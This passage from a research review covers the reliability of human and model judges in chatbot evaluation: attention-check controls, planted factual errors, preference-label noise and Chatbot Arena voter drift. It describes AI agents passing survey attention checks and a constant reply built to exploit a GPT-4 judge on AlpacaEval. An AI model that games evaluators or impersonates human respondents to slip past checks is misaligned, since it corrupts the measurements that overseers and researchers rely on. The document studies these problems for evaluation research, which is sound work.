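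With seven statements per conversation, each worker gave 35 ratings of genuine chatbots and seven of the control. The researchers tested whether each worker's two sets of ratings differed significantly. The p-value is the probability that someone whose ratings do not distinguish the control from the genuine chatbots would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. If it was 0.05 or more, the researchers discarded everything the worker had submitted.

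The pass rates in the three rounds were 69.5%, 56.0% and 69.0%. The second round repeated the first exactly, and with about 250 workers in each, the drop between them is too large to attribute to chance. The quality of crowd workers can evidently change a good deal between two runs of the same job, so the failure rate in one study is a poor predictor of the rate in the next.

The results for the chatbots were much steadier. The experiment compared ten chatbots, and after screening, their overall scores in the first two rounds had a correlation of 0.969. Tests of whether one chatbot was significantly better than another had the same result in both rounds for 82% of pairs.

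This is strong evidence that the ranking is repeatable, but weaker evidence that the screen made it repeatable. Each chatbot's average came from roughly 700 to 800 ratings, and Ji and colleagues point out that random errors largely cancel out over so many. Agreement between individual workers is better evidence of the screen's effect. Among pairs who had passed and had rated the same set of chatbots, the most common correlations were between 0.6 and 0.7, far above the near-random agreement among those who had failed. Repeatability also doesn't show that the ranking is correct, since a bias that most workers share would reappear in every round.

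Many crowdsourcing studies use known-good items instead, but these let through workers who rate everything highly. They would also have been impractical here. People rated conversations they had just held themselves, so the researchers could not insert a good one written in advance and would have needed a chatbot that was reliably good with every user. A reliably bad chatbot is easy to build and runs without supervision.

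The 0 to 100 rating scale comes from research on machine translation. Ji and colleagues cite as a precedent *Crowd-sourcing of human judgments of machine translation fluency*, a 2013 paper co-written by Yvette Graham, who is also one of Ji's co-authors. Such a fine scale lets the significance test use how much worse a worker rated the control, which a choice between "good" and "bad" would not record. Researchers can also use it to adjust for harsh and lenient workers by expressing each score relative to that worker's own average and spread.

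### How good is the screen?

A worker who enters 42 unrelated random numbers has at most a 5% chance of passing, because the test's threshold is 0.05. But a careless worker may instead take a random liking or dislike to each conversation and answer all seven statements accordingly. The control would then come last or second to last of the six conversations one time in three. In both cases, a standard rank-sum test that treated the 42 ratings as independent would find a significant difference, and the worker would pass.

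Attentive workers can also fail the screen. Suppose a worker finds the control worse than the genuine chatbots by one standard deviation of their ratings. With only seven ratings of the control, a one-sided test would miss the difference about 22% of the time, and more often if those ratings are positively correlated. Some of the genuine chatbots were poor, so a worker who happened to be assigned several of them had less of a difference to report. Discarding such workers removes honest low scores, so the screen may slightly inflate the scores of the weakest genuine systems.

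The pass rate is therefore not the same as the share of attentive workers. If 90% of attentive workers and 20% of careless ones pass, the Rogan–Gladen formula puts the attentive share in the second round at 51%, and about one in six of the workers the researchers kept would be careless. These pass rates are invented, but researchers could estimate real ones by asking some people to rate attentively and others to click at random. Adding a second conversation with a control would probably improve the screen more than adding statements about the first.

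Screening workers with the control also makes it unreliable for measuring how attentive the remaining workers are. They were kept because they scored it low, so their scores for it will make them look more attentive than they are. Measuring the lapse rate after screening requires another bad item that was not used in the selection.

### Failure rates in video rating

More recent studies of AI-generated video have also found that many raters fail quality checks. In *DREAM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 3,500 people in China scored the realism of face-swap videos, or deepfakes, from 1 to 5. Five of each person's 40 videos were checks, either real footage that deserved a 5 or very crude fakes that deserved a 1. Anyone who was off by more than one point on any check had to repeat the training and the whole session until they passed. This happened to 1,547 people (44.2%).

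Someone choosing scores at random would have only about a 1% chance of passing all five checks, but many honest raters would also fail. If careful raters each had an 11% chance of misjudging any one check, 44% of them would fail at least one.

Most of the participants had never heard of deepfakes, and Peng and colleagues attribute the failures partly to unfamiliarity and the difficulty of the task. People who spent less time on each video were fooled less often, perhaps because they were more confident. As in the chatbot experiment, working slowly did not guarantee good ratings. Retraining seems sensible when people fail because they don't yet understand the task, and the raters disagreed less about each video after the repeats. They may have disagreed less partly because they had learned which answers would let them finish.

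In *PhyGround*, Lin, Akbari and colleagues (2026) screened raters without planting any bad items. They recruited 459 people through universities to judge whether AI-generated videos obeyed the laws of physics, then excluded 23% of them, leaving 352. Their criteria for exclusion included giving the same score repeatedly, copying scores from one question to the next, disagreeing with other raters, and showing signs of low engagement. They then repeatedly split the remaining raters into two random halves, and the halves' overall rankings of eight video models had an average correlation of 0.93.

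Screening raters by their agreement with others is riskier than screening them with a planted item. If most people overlook a certain kind of physical error, the few who notice it will disagree with the majority and may be excluded. A planted video of a ball falling upwards would avoid this problem because the researchers already know the right answer, but it would detect only people who miss very obvious errors.

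These studies used different tasks, and their rules differed greatly in strictness, so their failure rates (23% to 44%) cannot be used to rank how careless people were.

### AI agents among the raters

All these checks assume that a person is answering. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that completes online surveys on its own. It passed 99.8% of standard attention checks in 6,000 trials. The checks included instructions to follow, logic puzzles, and questions meant to expose machines by asking for something a model can do but most people cannot. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) cites further tests, by the survey company CloudResearch and others, in which agents passed ordinary attention checks about as well as typical participants.

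A bad chatbot would probably not stop AI agents either. The control is meant to catch people who don't read the replies, whereas a language model processes all the text it is given. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 recognised ELIZA in every transcript, and a current model should easily score random, garbled replies below real ones. If AI agents replaced careless workers, the failure rate would fall and agreement between raters might well rise, even though the study would be measuring less human judgment.

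Other kinds of check can work. Prolific's authenticity checker flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and none of the 124 completed by people, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). The test used four commercial chatbots and an agent built by Prolific, and the lead author, Andrew Gordon, works for Prolific. With only 124 human surveys, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. The test also does not show how well the checker would detect an agent designed to evade it.

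How often agents actually take part is a separate question. Gordon called the press coverage of Westwood's study "a bit hyperbolic" and far removed from what is happening on the platforms. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman describes how some apparent bots in an earlier scare turned out to be people abroad who spoke little English and filled in surveys for money. A garbled chatbot might well expose such people, since they would struggle to tell its replies from sensible ones.

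Partial use of AI looks more common than full automation. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that 34% of participants on a major crowdsourcing platform said they had used language models to answer open-ended questions. A worker might rate the chatbots without help but have a model write the explanation, which would make written reasons like those in the Turing tests less trustworthy. Jones and Bergen prevented people from pasting text into the chat, which discourages this but does not rule it out.

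To cover both cases, *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) put eighteen checks into a single survey, two of them based on timing. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses* reports that AI use also shows up in patterns across a person's whole set of answers, not only in single answers. Studies that compare pairs of answers could look for such a pattern by swapping the positions of the two answers. Dekoninck and colleagues found that model judges are far more sensitive to position than people are, so a rater whose preferences keep changing with the order may be a model. A rater whose preferences stay the same is not necessarily human, because newer models may be less sensitive to order.

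## Which flaws do judges miss when they compare two answers?

A garbled answer is obviously bad, but a wrong answer can also be fluent and well organised. An attentive judge who prefers such an answer to a correct one either missed the error or noticed it and cared more about something else. Experiments with planted errors can help researchers tell which happened.

### Wrong facts, bad grammar and short answers

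Wu and Aji (2025), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general-knowledge questions. Of the six versions that were about 100 words long, one was correct, three contained factual errors of increasing severity, and two imitated a learner of English who makes spelling or grammatical mistakes. The other six repeated this pattern at about half the length. The minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers, and the major ones were much cruder. For example, one answer about how to deal with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of yoga and flute-playing.

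Wu and Aji paired each version with every other version of the same answer twice, once in each order, which made 5,280 comparisons. About 377 crowd workers split these among them, judging roughly 14 each, and had to wait 20 seconds before submitting a verdict. Twenty people with at least a master's degree, whom Wu and Aji call experts, attended two training sessions and judged a sample of 200 comparisons. GPT-4 also judged the answers.

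The table gives the resulting Elo ratings. The percentage after each rating is the predicted chance that the full-length correct answer beats that version.

| Version of the answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 (52%) | 1137 (54%) | 1415 (60%) |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 (58%) | 1024 (69%) | 1206 (83%) |
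| Several major factual errors | 1025 (59%) | 892 (83%) | 861 (97%) |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 (57%) | 1138 (53%) | 1213 (82%) |
| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 (61%) | 1108 (58%) | 771 (98%) |
| Correct, half the length | 970 (67%) | 1029 (68%) | 1096 (90%) |

Crowd workers hardly marked answers down for factual errors. Going by their ratings, a correct answer would beat one with several major errors only 59% of the time, compared with 83% for the experts and 97% for GPT-4. Crowd workers objected more to brevity, and would choose a long answer full of major errors over a short correct one about 58% of the time. The experts would choose the short one 69% of the time. Their verdicts on major errors do not fit Wu and Aji's conclusion that judges rate factual errors more favourably than brevity or bad grammar.

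The experts did dislike short answers. Wu and Aji describe them as the least biased towards length, because the longer answer won only 51.9% of their decisive comparisons, against 57.1% for crowd workers and 67.9% for GPT-4, but those figures include many pairs of nearly equal length. Halving an answer's length lowered its rating by about 150 points on average with the experts and about 90 with the crowd workers. Preferring the longer answer isn't necessarily a mistake, since 100 words can hold more useful detail than 50.

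### Did the judges miss the errors or forgive them?

In a further test, Wu and Aji asked for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language. Most crowd workers evidently missed the errors, rather than noticing them and giving them little weight, since errors they had noticed should have counted heavily against an answer's accuracy. The workers' accuracy ratings were 1056 for the correct answer and 1030 for the one with several major errors. With ratings that close, the correct answer would be expected to win just 54% of the time.

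GPT-4 noticed many of the errors but gave them little weight when it judged overall quality. It scored full-length answers with several minor errors above short correct ones (1206 against 1096), and its explanations sometimes acknowledged errors in the answer it preferred. When it judged accuracy alone, it scored the short correct answers much higher (1158 against 993). A more specific question can therefore help, but mainly when the judge already notices the errors.

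Carelessness explains some of the crowd workers' results, but probably not all. Their lowest-rated version, at 921, was a short answer with grammatical mistakes. The correct answer should beat it 73% of the time, so by the doubling rule at most 55% of their votes were random. Even if that many were, attentive workers would have chosen the correct answer over one with several major errors only about 71% of the time.

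The experts' 83% is much less certain than the crowd workers' 59%. The experts judged only 200 comparisons, with each version appearing in about 33 of them and each pair of versions in about three. The 83% is therefore a prediction from the ratings rather than a count of votes, and the rating gap used to calculate it has a margin of error of at least 100 points. The true figure could also be higher, because every rating starts at 1000 and 33 votes may be too few to move it to its proper level. The experts probably caught more errors than the crowd workers, but we can't tell precisely how many more from this study.

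The design also limits how far the results apply to other tasks. Wu and Aji left out mathematics, programming and creative writing so that anyone could judge the answers. On specialised questions, people without the relevant training would presumably miss more. GPT-4 wrote each version separately, so the versions differed in wording and content as well as in the planted flaw. In a well-made series of progressively worse answers, only the flaw would change. As a judge, GPT-4 may also have found its own errors unusually easy to recognise. Ratings from Claude-1, an early Anthropic model that did not write the answers, predict that the correct answer would beat the one with major errors 88% of the time.

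### Errors in a confident voice

Two studies of 2023 models help explain why people miss factual errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) first checked that their crowd workers were paying attention by sometimes replacing an answer with one the same model had written for a different prompt. This control works much like a null system. Workers rated the replacement lower than the other answer in the pair more than 97% of the time so, by the doubling rule, their lapse rate was below 6%.

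In a second experiment with a similar set-up, hidden instructions made the models write in a cautious or an assertive tone. The workers marked errors in the answers and were advised to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked a subset carefully themselves. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Tone of the answer | Crowd workers | Researchers |
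|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers marked the fewest errors in the assertive answers, even though those answers contained the most. Even if every error they marked was real, they caught only about 57% of the wrong answers in the cautious tone, 21% in the normal tone and 9% in the assertive tone.

These shares probably understate what individual workers noticed. Each answer had about four raters and the researchers counted the most common verdict, so an error that only one person spotted was usually not counted. The researchers themselves checked only about 50 to 60 answers per tone, and they acknowledge that their checks were not strictly unbiased, so the true error rate may rise less steeply with assertiveness than the table suggests. But the gap between the workers' and researchers' figures for the assertive answers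 is far too large for sampling error to explain.

Workers also had trouble separating one flaw from another. They marked the replacement answers as less factual, although a statement's truth doesn't depend on which question it answers. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a general impression of an answer and let it affect how they rate each kind of error. This habit would also favor confident, well-written answers.

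In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues unintentionally created a weak baseline when they trained smaller open models on published ChatGPT conversations, hoping to copy ChatGPT's abilities cheaply. In blind comparisons on 255 prompts, 71 crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

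Targeted tests gave a very different result. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the larger model scored 20 before the training and 15 afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31. The imitation models had learned how ChatGPT writes. The share of their answers written in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, and they usually used lists where ChatGPT did. Gudibande and colleagues show one reply about machine learning that has the same layout as ChatGPT's but is wrong throughout.

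"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" concludes that workers without specialist knowledge or much time missed factual errors. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the workers did not judge answers to Natural Questions. The imitations may have been good at some of the 255 prompts, particularly those that called for general advice. Planting errors in the answers avoids this ambiguity because researchers then know which flaws the judges should find.

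### Newer models and expert judges

In more recent studies, people still miss errors. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Defines "Best"?* that arena voters picked the right answer to a maths problem over a wrong one 74% of the time. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) fact-checked a small sample of real conversations. Of 12 answers that made factual claims, nine contained at least one error, and most of the errors were plausible, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book by a real author. Two users chose the option with the most mistakes. Another user, an expert on Italian comics, kept questioning the model until it made something up.

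Trained annotators can miss many errors too. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) re-examined 500 summaries that earlier annotators had labelled as factually consistent with their source texts. A language model flagged possible errors, and human reviewers confirmed factual inconsistencies in 128 of the summaries, about a quarter. People could often recognise an error once it was pointed out, which suggests that much of the difficulty is finding it.

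In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience compared answers to 30 realistic legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers, following instructions to make them excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, including precision, completeness and reasoning. Across 1,530 comparisons, the lawyers preferred the answer meant to be better 66.9% of the time.

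The better answers were usually longer, so the researchers ran 300 more comparisons in which they reversed which answer was longer by regenerating the weaker one. They estimate that length was associated with about 66% of the better answers' advantage over chance, or roughly 11 of the 17 percentage points above 50%. By this estimate, the better answers would win about 56% of the time without the advantage of length. The estimate assumes that extra length helps the better answer as much as reduced length hurts it. It doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased, because careful legal work often needs room for exceptions and detailed reasoning.

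These results are not directly comparable with Wu and Aji's because Yang and colleagues varied overall quality rather than planting particular errors, and deliberately kept the differences small. GPT-5.4 had similar difficulty, preferring the excellent answer to the good one in 69 of 100 comparisons and the good one to the intermediate one in 67. An experienced lawyer who often chose the "wrong" answer may sometimes have had good reasons, since asking for a worse answer does not guarantee that it will be worse.

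Pooling the lawyers' verdicts helped a great deal. Within each task, the ranking based on all their comparisons correlated with the intended order at 0.908 on average. Detailed scoring sheets worked much worse, with a correlation of 0.150, and took more than twice as long to complete. On about three quarters of the criteria, answers of different quality received the same score. Breaking a judgment into parts, as Wu and Aji recommend, therefore doesn't always make flaws easier to detect.

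Researchers can also plant an error in the labelling process. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI answers and explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly presented the rejected answer as the person's choice. Participants did not object in 91% of these cases. One participant chose an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, as "specific and accurate".

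Participants could notice a swap without objecting to it. By Wu's count, 40% of them showed some awareness of the swaps, and some described them only when a questionnaire asked about them afterwards. The result does show that a sensible written reason is weak evidence that a judge actually chose on those grounds, so developers who read labellers' explanations to check whether they noticed an error could easily be misled. It does not show that the original choices were bad.

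### What a model learns from these preferences

Developers often use preference labels to train a reward model, which predicts what judges will prefer and gives each answer a score. They then train a chatbot to produce answers that score highly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if judges prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, the difference between the scores is

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

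If judges cannot see a flaw and the answers are otherwise equally good, p is 0.5 and the difference is zero, so the chatbot isn't penalized for the flaw. Collecting more labels only makes the estimate of zero more precise.

Wu and Aji's ratings imply penalties for flaws that judges notice only some of the time. With crowd workers, several major errors would lower an answer's score by about 0.38, while halving its length would lower it by about 0.70. A chatbot trained on these preferences would therefore be penalized more for brevity than for serious errors. With experts, it would be penalized more for the errors, at about 1.55 compared with 0.77 for the halved length.

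Judges may even reward a flaw if it usually accompanies something they like. In experiments by Hosking and colleagues, assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), and factual errors lowered those scores much less than refusals did. If confident answers win more often and their errors go unnoticed, training will favour confidence whether or not the model is right. Llama 2, which Meta trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. This is consistent with such an effect, but the models differed in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

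Accuracy checks may not reveal the damage from wrong labels. Wu trained reward models on a public set of preference labels with some labels reversed at random. Reversing 10% of them lowered accuracy on held-out comparisons by only 0.9 percentage points. The average score difference between preferred and rejected answers was more sensitive, falling by half when about 16% of labels were wrong for a smaller model and 33% for a larger one. The smaller model's scores also came to depend more on length, with the correlation rising from 0.16 to 0.39 when half of the labels were reversed.

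It also mattered which pairs had the wrong labels. When Wu reversed 30% of the labels, the harm was far greater if the reversed pairs had answers close in quality than if they were lopsided, with one answer much better than the other. Brocai and Becker found the opposite for leaderboards, where mistakes on lopsided pairs do the most damage. Wu's result is a problem for training because two fluent answers that differ in one wrong fact will usually seem close to the judge.

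A blind spot shared among judges would be even harder to detect than random mistakes. Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons that similar judges have labelled. If those judges miss the same errors, a reward model that ignores the errors will agree with them and look accurate.

Developers can plant flaws in answers instead of relying on judges to find them. *SeaPO* (2025) has a language model insert a specified error into an existing answer and uses the altered version as the rejected answer in training. As long as the model does insert an error, the label is correct even if no human judge would have noticed it. But this training directly penalises only the kinds of error that the developers thought to plant, and artificial errors may be easier to recognise than natural ones.

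Another option is to give labellers better help. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people without AI tools agreed with reference labels on 81% of the pairs with a fairly uncontroversial answer, and a language model alone agreed on 75%. People and the model together reached 87%, and adding retrieved examples of similar pairs raised the figure to 93%. The reference labels also came from people, so higher agreement may not mean that the labellers caught more errors.

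### Model judges have different blind spots

Replacing human judges with a model changes which flaws go unpenalized. In Wu and Aji's experiment, GPT-4 caught far more factual errors than crowd workers, but it rated answers with grammatical mistakes (771) below answers with major factual errors (861). The experts strongly preferred the ungrammatical answers, rating them 1108 against 892. GPT-4 would therefore tend to choose a polished but wrong answer over a correct but ungrammatical one.

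Newer comparisons also show that people and models weigh flaws differently. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) examined answers that contained the expected information but also included unnecessary material with mistakes. Human annotators tended to reject an answer if they considered the mistake important, wherever it appeared, while model judges tended to accept it because the expected information was there. The pattern appeared in only 14 answers, which is too few to estimate how often it happens.

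*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) altered answers to make them vaguer, more flattering or heavier in jargon, among other changes, and compared the verdicts of models and people. The model judges favoured the altered answers more than people did, particularly the vague and the flattering ones. A developer who switched to model judges to catch factual errors might reward vagueness instead.

Models can miss many planted errors even when finding them is their only task. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested current models and two commercial reviewing tools on ten psychology papers in which Litvak had planted 100 errors. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30. All the systems together found 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak did not count false alarms, so a system that found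 many errors may also have reported many that weren't there.

Model judges can prefer an irrelevant reply to a real answer. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested a null system, a program that gave the same irrelevant reply to every prompt. It achieved a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a version of GPT-4 chooses between a system's answer and a reference answer for each of 805 prompts. The best genuine system with a verified result had scored 57.5%.

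Inattention cannot explain this, because the null system won well over half of its comparisons (76.9%) even before the adjustment for length. The researchers had designed its reply to exploit a weakness in the model judge. When they tried simpler constant replies that only praised themselves, the same judge gave them win rates below 1%, which implies a lapse rate of less than 2%. A judge can look almost perfectly reliable against an ordinary null system and still fail against one built to deceive it.

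The 86.5% does not measure how often people would choose such a reply. The reply exploits a weakness in how a language model processes the comparison, while a person who read both answers would see that one had nothing to do with the question. Zheng and colleagues assume, without testing it, that the null system would have a win rate of zero with human judges. That is probably too low for crowd workers, since some of them would vote for the null system without reading the answers.

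## What do old and weak models reveal about arena voters?

A public arena accumulates weak models even if no one adds them deliberately, because models that were competitive when they joined stay in the pool as better ones arrive. Llama-2-13b-chat, a small open model from Meta, joined Chatbot Arena in July 2023 and was still appearing in battles in May 2024, the month GPT-4o joined. Voters don't see the models' names when they compare answers. A vote for an old model over a leading one may be careless, so old models work as attention checks, but only rough ones, because an old model sometimes gives the better answer.

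### From votes to a ranking

After reading the two anonymous answers, a visitor can vote immediately or keep chatting with both models until one seems better. Chiang and colleagues discarded conversations that mentioned a model or company by name, since those votes might not have been blind. They then fitted the Bradley–Terry model, which finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. A plain average of win rates would favour any model that happened to be matched with weak opponents.

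The platform more often showed pairs of models of similar strength, where the outcome is most uncertain. To compensate, the 2024 method divides each vote's weight by the probability of drawing that pair, so a vote on a pair that comes up once in 1,000 battles counts ten times as much as one on a pair that comes up once in 100. Lopsided pairs come up rarely, so a careless vote for a very weak model gets extra weight, and errors in these comparisons do the most damage to a ranking. A model's published rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own.

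The platform, now called Arena, still fits ratings in this way but has changed how it collects votes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), since March 2026 it has converted 10% of ordinary one-model chats into battles between two random models, and since May those votes have counted towards the rankings. Users can skip the vote, but those who vote must pick a winner. Arena found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and added a term to the rating model to correct for this. Some may have clicked the first answer just to get back to their conversation.

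Since September 2025 Arena has also removed votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, and in January 2026 it began applying its vote filters more consistently. Chiang and colleagues describe an early version of such a filter, which compares each of a user's votes with past votes on the same pair of models and combines the evidence. In a small test it flagged 13 of 25 users who had typed garbled or heavily repeated prompts, and one of 25 normal users. A vote between evenly matched models reveals little about the voter, so such a filter also depends on pairs in which one model is much stronger. It can do little about people who vote only two or three times.

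### How often does a weak model beat a strong one?

Chiang and colleagues examined 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading model, and Llama-2-13b-chat. Arena users preferred GPT-4-Turbo in 81.2% of them, so Llama won at most 18.8%. By the doubling rule, no more than about 38% of these votes were random, though sampling error alone could put that ceiling anywhere from 25% to 50%. After one week of voting, the ratings on the platform's first leaderboard predicted that the worst of the nine models would beat the best 14% of the time. That implies a lower ceiling of 28%, but it is based on a prediction rather than a count of votes.

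If voters are equally careless across all model pairs, the most lopsided pair gives the lowest ceiling on careless voting. GPT-3.5-Turbo won up to 23.7% of its battles with GPT-4-Turbo, which gives a ceiling of 47%, higher than the 38% from Llama. Researchers who search hundreds of pairs for the lowest figure should set a minimum number of votes, or they will select a pair in which the weak model was unlucky.

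The ceiling is probably well above the true lapse rate. Two graduate students judged the same battles blind, spending three to five minutes on each and checking facts with a search engine. One gave Llama 10.6% of the wins and the other 13.1%. If their average is Llama's true win rate, a lapse rate of about 18% would explain the users' result. The same method gives about 27% for the GPT-3.5-Turbo battles. Even these estimates treat every difference between the users and the students as random, but Chiang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. GPT-4, judging the same answers, gave GPT-4-Turbo only 78.8% of the wins in its battles with Llama. Inattention cannot explain a model judge's votes, so an upset rate of about 20% is possible even when judges are attentive.

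A more recent result looks much worse for voters. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) cites an analysis by Arena's team in which twelve AI models judged 1,460 English battles from 2026. When all twelve chose the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. If the answer the models rejected was worse every time, up to 79% of the votes in those battles could have been random.

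Other votes that Han and Kim examined make a lapse rate of 79% implausible for the platform as a whole. At that rate, even a system that deserved to win every battle would win only 60.6%. In 23 of the 33 pairs of systems they studied from an earlier release of Arena votes, the preferred system had a win rate of at least 60%. Nearly all of those systems would have had to be better than their opponents on practically every prompt. It is more likely that the twelve models share preferences that people do not. Their unanimous rejection of an answer does not make it a weak baseline, because nobody independently established that the answer was bad.

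Individual votes can still be noisy even when their total is informative. In the same 23 pairs, Han and Kim repeatedly drew small samples of human votes and checked whether each sample had the same winner as the full data. In 15 pairs, samples of 25 votes had the same winner at least 95% of the time. Another seven pairs reached that rate with samples of 50, and the last pair reached it with samples of 100.

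### Prompts on which a weak model can fairly win

Suppose two models are equally good on 40% of prompts and the stronger always wins on the rest. The weaker model will then win 20% of battles even if every voter reads carefully. This alone could account for Llama's wins over GPT-4-Turbo.

Chiang and colleagues measured how much the topic matters by comparing an older GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on programming games in Python and 86.7% on a harder kind of C++ programming. Its win rate was 66.7% for poetry, 58.3% for travel itineraries and 53.3% for film recommendations, where almost any fluent answer is acceptable. With so few prompts per topic, the smaller differences may be chance, but the gap between game programming and films is too large to be chance.

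A researcher who wants to estimate carelessness should therefore count upsets only on prompts where the old model is outclassed. If it won 3% of the game-programming battles, at most 6% of the votes on those prompts would be random. This kind of estimate became easier in November 2025, when Arena introduced an "Expert" category, which contains the 5.5% of prompts that demand the most reasoning and separates models more sharply. Under LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, the platform has also promised since July 2025 to share all the votes behind its public leaderboard. However, voters who cannot run or understand the code may guess, so the rate of random votes may be higher on hard prompts than on the rest of the site.

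### Voters who became harder to satisfy

Researchers can also use old models to check whether voters change over time. Chen and colleagues started with the platform's public log of about 1.8 million battles and kept the 1,260,967 blind votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of frozen models. A frozen model is either a dated version that the vendor promises not to alter or an open model with published weights. The team excluded models listed under 23 names, such as "gemini-pro", that could refer to a changing model.

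Their model of a verdict is simple. A voter perceives the two answers as having qualities q_a and q_b, and holds a standard r that an answer must reach. The voter chooses "both are bad" if

max(q_a, q_b) < r

and otherwise picks the better answer or calls a tie. To follow this verdict over time, Chen and colleagues gave each of the 2,231 pairs its own baseline rate and estimated one shared monthly trend around those baselines. The trend therefore reflects changing verdicts on the same two models, whatever new models joined in the meantime.

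The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The share of ties did not change, so the extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes for one answer or the other.

Voters' choices between models were much steadier than their use of "both are bad". When voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model 66.5% of the time, with no trend. From January to mid-August, the 95% interval for the change in that rate ran from −1.9 to +1.9 points, while "both are bad" rose by about 14 points. More random votes would have pulled the 66.5% towards 50%. A fall of 1.9 points is about 12% of the 16.5-point margin over 50%, so the share of attentive votes probably did not fall by more than about 12% over those months.

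That conclusion does not extend to 2023. The stronger model's share dropped in the first months, at one point to 9.4 points below its May 2023 level, and never fully recovered. Voters may have become less careful once the novelty wore off, but the early data contain few votes on a small set of models. Even in 2024, voters' attention could have changed while the share stayed steady, if the pairs of answers they stopped choosing between were unusually close or lopsided.

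The same people seem to have become stricter over time, and stricter people also seem to have arrived. Among 24,508 voter identifiers seen over at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month within the same identifier, and by 2.30 when the same identifier judged the same pair again more than a month later. First-time voters were also harsher the later they arrived, by 1.25 points for each month. However, an identifier comes from an internet address, so several people may share one.

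Chen and colleagues also tested explanations that have nothing to do with the voters' standards:

| Votes included or adjustment made | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (points) |
|---|---|
| All votes on frozen pairs | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for language, topic and difficulty of prompts | 1.63 |
| Easy English prompts with a single exchange | 1.30 |
| Only models whose answers kept the same length | 1.16 |
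| Only changes between one edit of the voting page and the next | 1.03 |

The rise shrinks under the stricter tests but never disappears. Harder prompts remain the best alternative explanation because the log contains only difficulty labels assigned by an AI model, not the prompts themselves. People who have learned what chatbots can do may ask for more in ways those labels don't capture.

Voters were no harsher after seeing a strong model in the previous battle, which suggests that their judgments changed gradually rather than in reaction to a momentary contrast. We cannot tell from the votes whether people raised their standard r or began to notice more flaws, which would lower the perceived qualities q. Chen and colleagues suggest testing this with answers that have known flaws. If voters are scrutinising answers more closely, they should increasingly choose a correct answer over a copy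 with a planted false date. If they have only raised their standard, that preference should stay the same, but they should reject both answers more often.

### Frozen models as anchors

Seventeen of the 18 most frequently judged frozen models had a significant rise in "both are bad" votes. A developer watching only one of them would have concluded that it was getting worse. To correct for this drift, Chen and colleagues estimated how much harsher voters were in each month, using only pairs that did not include the model being corrected, and subtracted that estimate. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month, or by about 86%.

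For example, suppose voters reject both answers in 17% of a model's battles in January and 24% in May. If rejections on the frozen reference pairs rose by 6 points over the same months, only 1 point of the model's 7-point rise could be specific to the model. The subtraction doesn't show why the reference pairs drifted. If the platform had shortened every model's answers in March, it would remove the resulting decline in the answers along with any change in the voters.

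An absolute verdict such as "both are bad" can't be interpreted without a date and a reference point, whereas a choice between two answers is easier to compare across months. By the ratings Chen and colleagues calculated, a typical model from August 2024 would score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers at about the same rate at the end of that period (20.6%) as at the beginning (19.4%), so the rejection rate alone would not have shown the improvement. Developers who train models on labels of "acceptable" and "unacceptable" answers have the same problem when they pool labels from different years.

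The drift can also distort a lapse rate if the platform counts "both are bad" as half a win for each side. If such votes replaced 1.71 points of a null system's losses every month, the estimated lapse rate would rise by 1.71 points a month even if voters' attention never changed. Counting only decisive votes avoids this.

### What random votes do to a ranking

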